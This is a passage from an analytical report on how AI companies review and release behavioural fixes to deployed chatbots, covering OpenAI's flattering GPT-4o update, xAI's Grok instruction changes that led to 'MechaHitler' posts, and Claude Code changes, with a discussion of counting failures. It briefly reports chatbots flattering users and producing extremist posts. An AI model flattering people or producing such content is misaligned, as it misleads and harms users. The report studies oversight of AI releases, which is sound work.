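A gradual release partly avoids the choice between reviewing and reversing. An update given first to 1% of OpenAI's users would still reach 5 million people, enough to produce about five cases a week of a one-in-a-million fault on the assumption used above, and far fewer people would be harmed while staff looked for it. But OpenAI did try the flattering update on a small group first, and those users liked it, so a gradual release is only useful if the company measures something that would lead it to stop the release.

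By contrast, the case for reviewing the word limit is easy to make. Claude Code's answers were somewhat long, and a few more days of them would have done little harm. Anthropic used the broader evaluations within days of the change, so they either existed already or were quick to assemble. Most of the fixes in these cases addressed complaints that could have waited.

### Edits the owner wanted

A review can't prevent a failure if the people in charge want the change that causes it. Musk had complained publicly about Grok's politics, and the July instructions moved its answers towards his views. A reviewer at xAI who objected to them would have been objecting to the owner's stated purpose. The Decoder reports that on July 15, a week after the Hitler posts, xAI brought back a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. Since the company still wanted the instruction after seeing those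 posts, it seems very likely that a review on July 6 would have approved it.

A review could still have helped. Musk wanted a less left-wing chatbot, but there is no sign that he wanted it to call itself MechaHitler, and xAI disabled the account's replies when it did. If testers had run the full system in hostile threads on the evening of July 7 and shown him the results, xAI would probably have delayed the release or changed the instructions. A review could have prevented this side effect without changing the purpose, but it is much less likely to prevent a failure when the public objects to the purpose itself, as with the February instruction to ignore Musk's critics.

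OpenAI's case partly resembles xAI's, though it is less extreme. Its managers wanted people to come back every day, and flattery helped with that, even though they didn't want flattery itself. Anthropic applies a similar test to new features of Claude Code, releasing them to the public only after they attract and keep enough users among its own employees. That makes sense for a programming tool, because users can usually tell whether it worked. It would be a poor test of a companion or an adviser, because people may return to one for the same qualities that harm them.

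An outside reviewer with the power to stop a release would be harder to overrule. None of the three companies promised one in its post-mortem, and all three left the final decision with the managers who had approved the faulty changes.

### The fixes nobody hears about

This report covers only fixes that failed or appeared to fail, because fixes that work rarely make the news. Even if every failure followed a narrow review, that wouldn't show that narrow review makes failure more likely, because most successful fixes may have had a narrow review too.

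| Kind of review | Fixes | Public failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| System-level | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The width of the review made no difference. Nine of the ten failures followed a narrow review, so someone who read only about the failures would wrongly conclude that wider review would have prevented them.

To calculate a failure rate, we would need the total number of fixes. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o and withdrawn one, a rate of 20%. With so few updates, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. If the March update also counts as a failure because it was too flattering, the rate rises to 40%.

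Release notes provide a larger sample. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists 11 versions from the one that fixed the clearing bug on April 10, 2026, through the one that removed the word limit on April 20. By September 18, it had listed about 140 versions since April 10, nearly one a day. Even if a careful study found that none of these versions had caused a serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as about 2% under the 3/p rule.

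Versions are a poor unit for such a count, however. The one released on September 18 contains more than 40 changes, mostly repairs to crashes and error messages. Few of them look like fixes to Claude's behaviour, but it isn't always possible to tell. For example, one change makes Claude Code read a project's AGENTS.md file when there is no CLAUDE.md. This adds instructions to the model's input, so Claude might well behave differently. Some version numbers are also missing from the changelog, and a company can change things on its servers without releasing a new version. A study that counted only what the changelog describes as a change in behaviour would miss some of the changes that matter most here.

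The failures are also hard to count. The AI Incident Database and similar collections depend on people reporting what went wrong, so they contain failures that attracted attention and no successful fixes. User complaints are an unreliable substitute. In the second half of 2023, according to The Decoder, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", while the company denied making significant changes to its models after release. Programmers will file detailed bug reports within days of a regression that annoys them, but one that affects lonely people late at night may never reach a database.

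The companies could answer this question much better from their own records. They know every change they made, what it was for and which tests it passed. They could follow each change for, say, 30 days and have people who don't know how it was reviewed decide whether it had caused a regression. Comparing changes that got wider review with those that didn't would still be unfair if the riskiest changes got the widest review, because those changes would fail more often even if the review helped. A company could solve this by choosing at random which of its routine changes receive a system-level review, then comparing how many in each group it later has to reverse.
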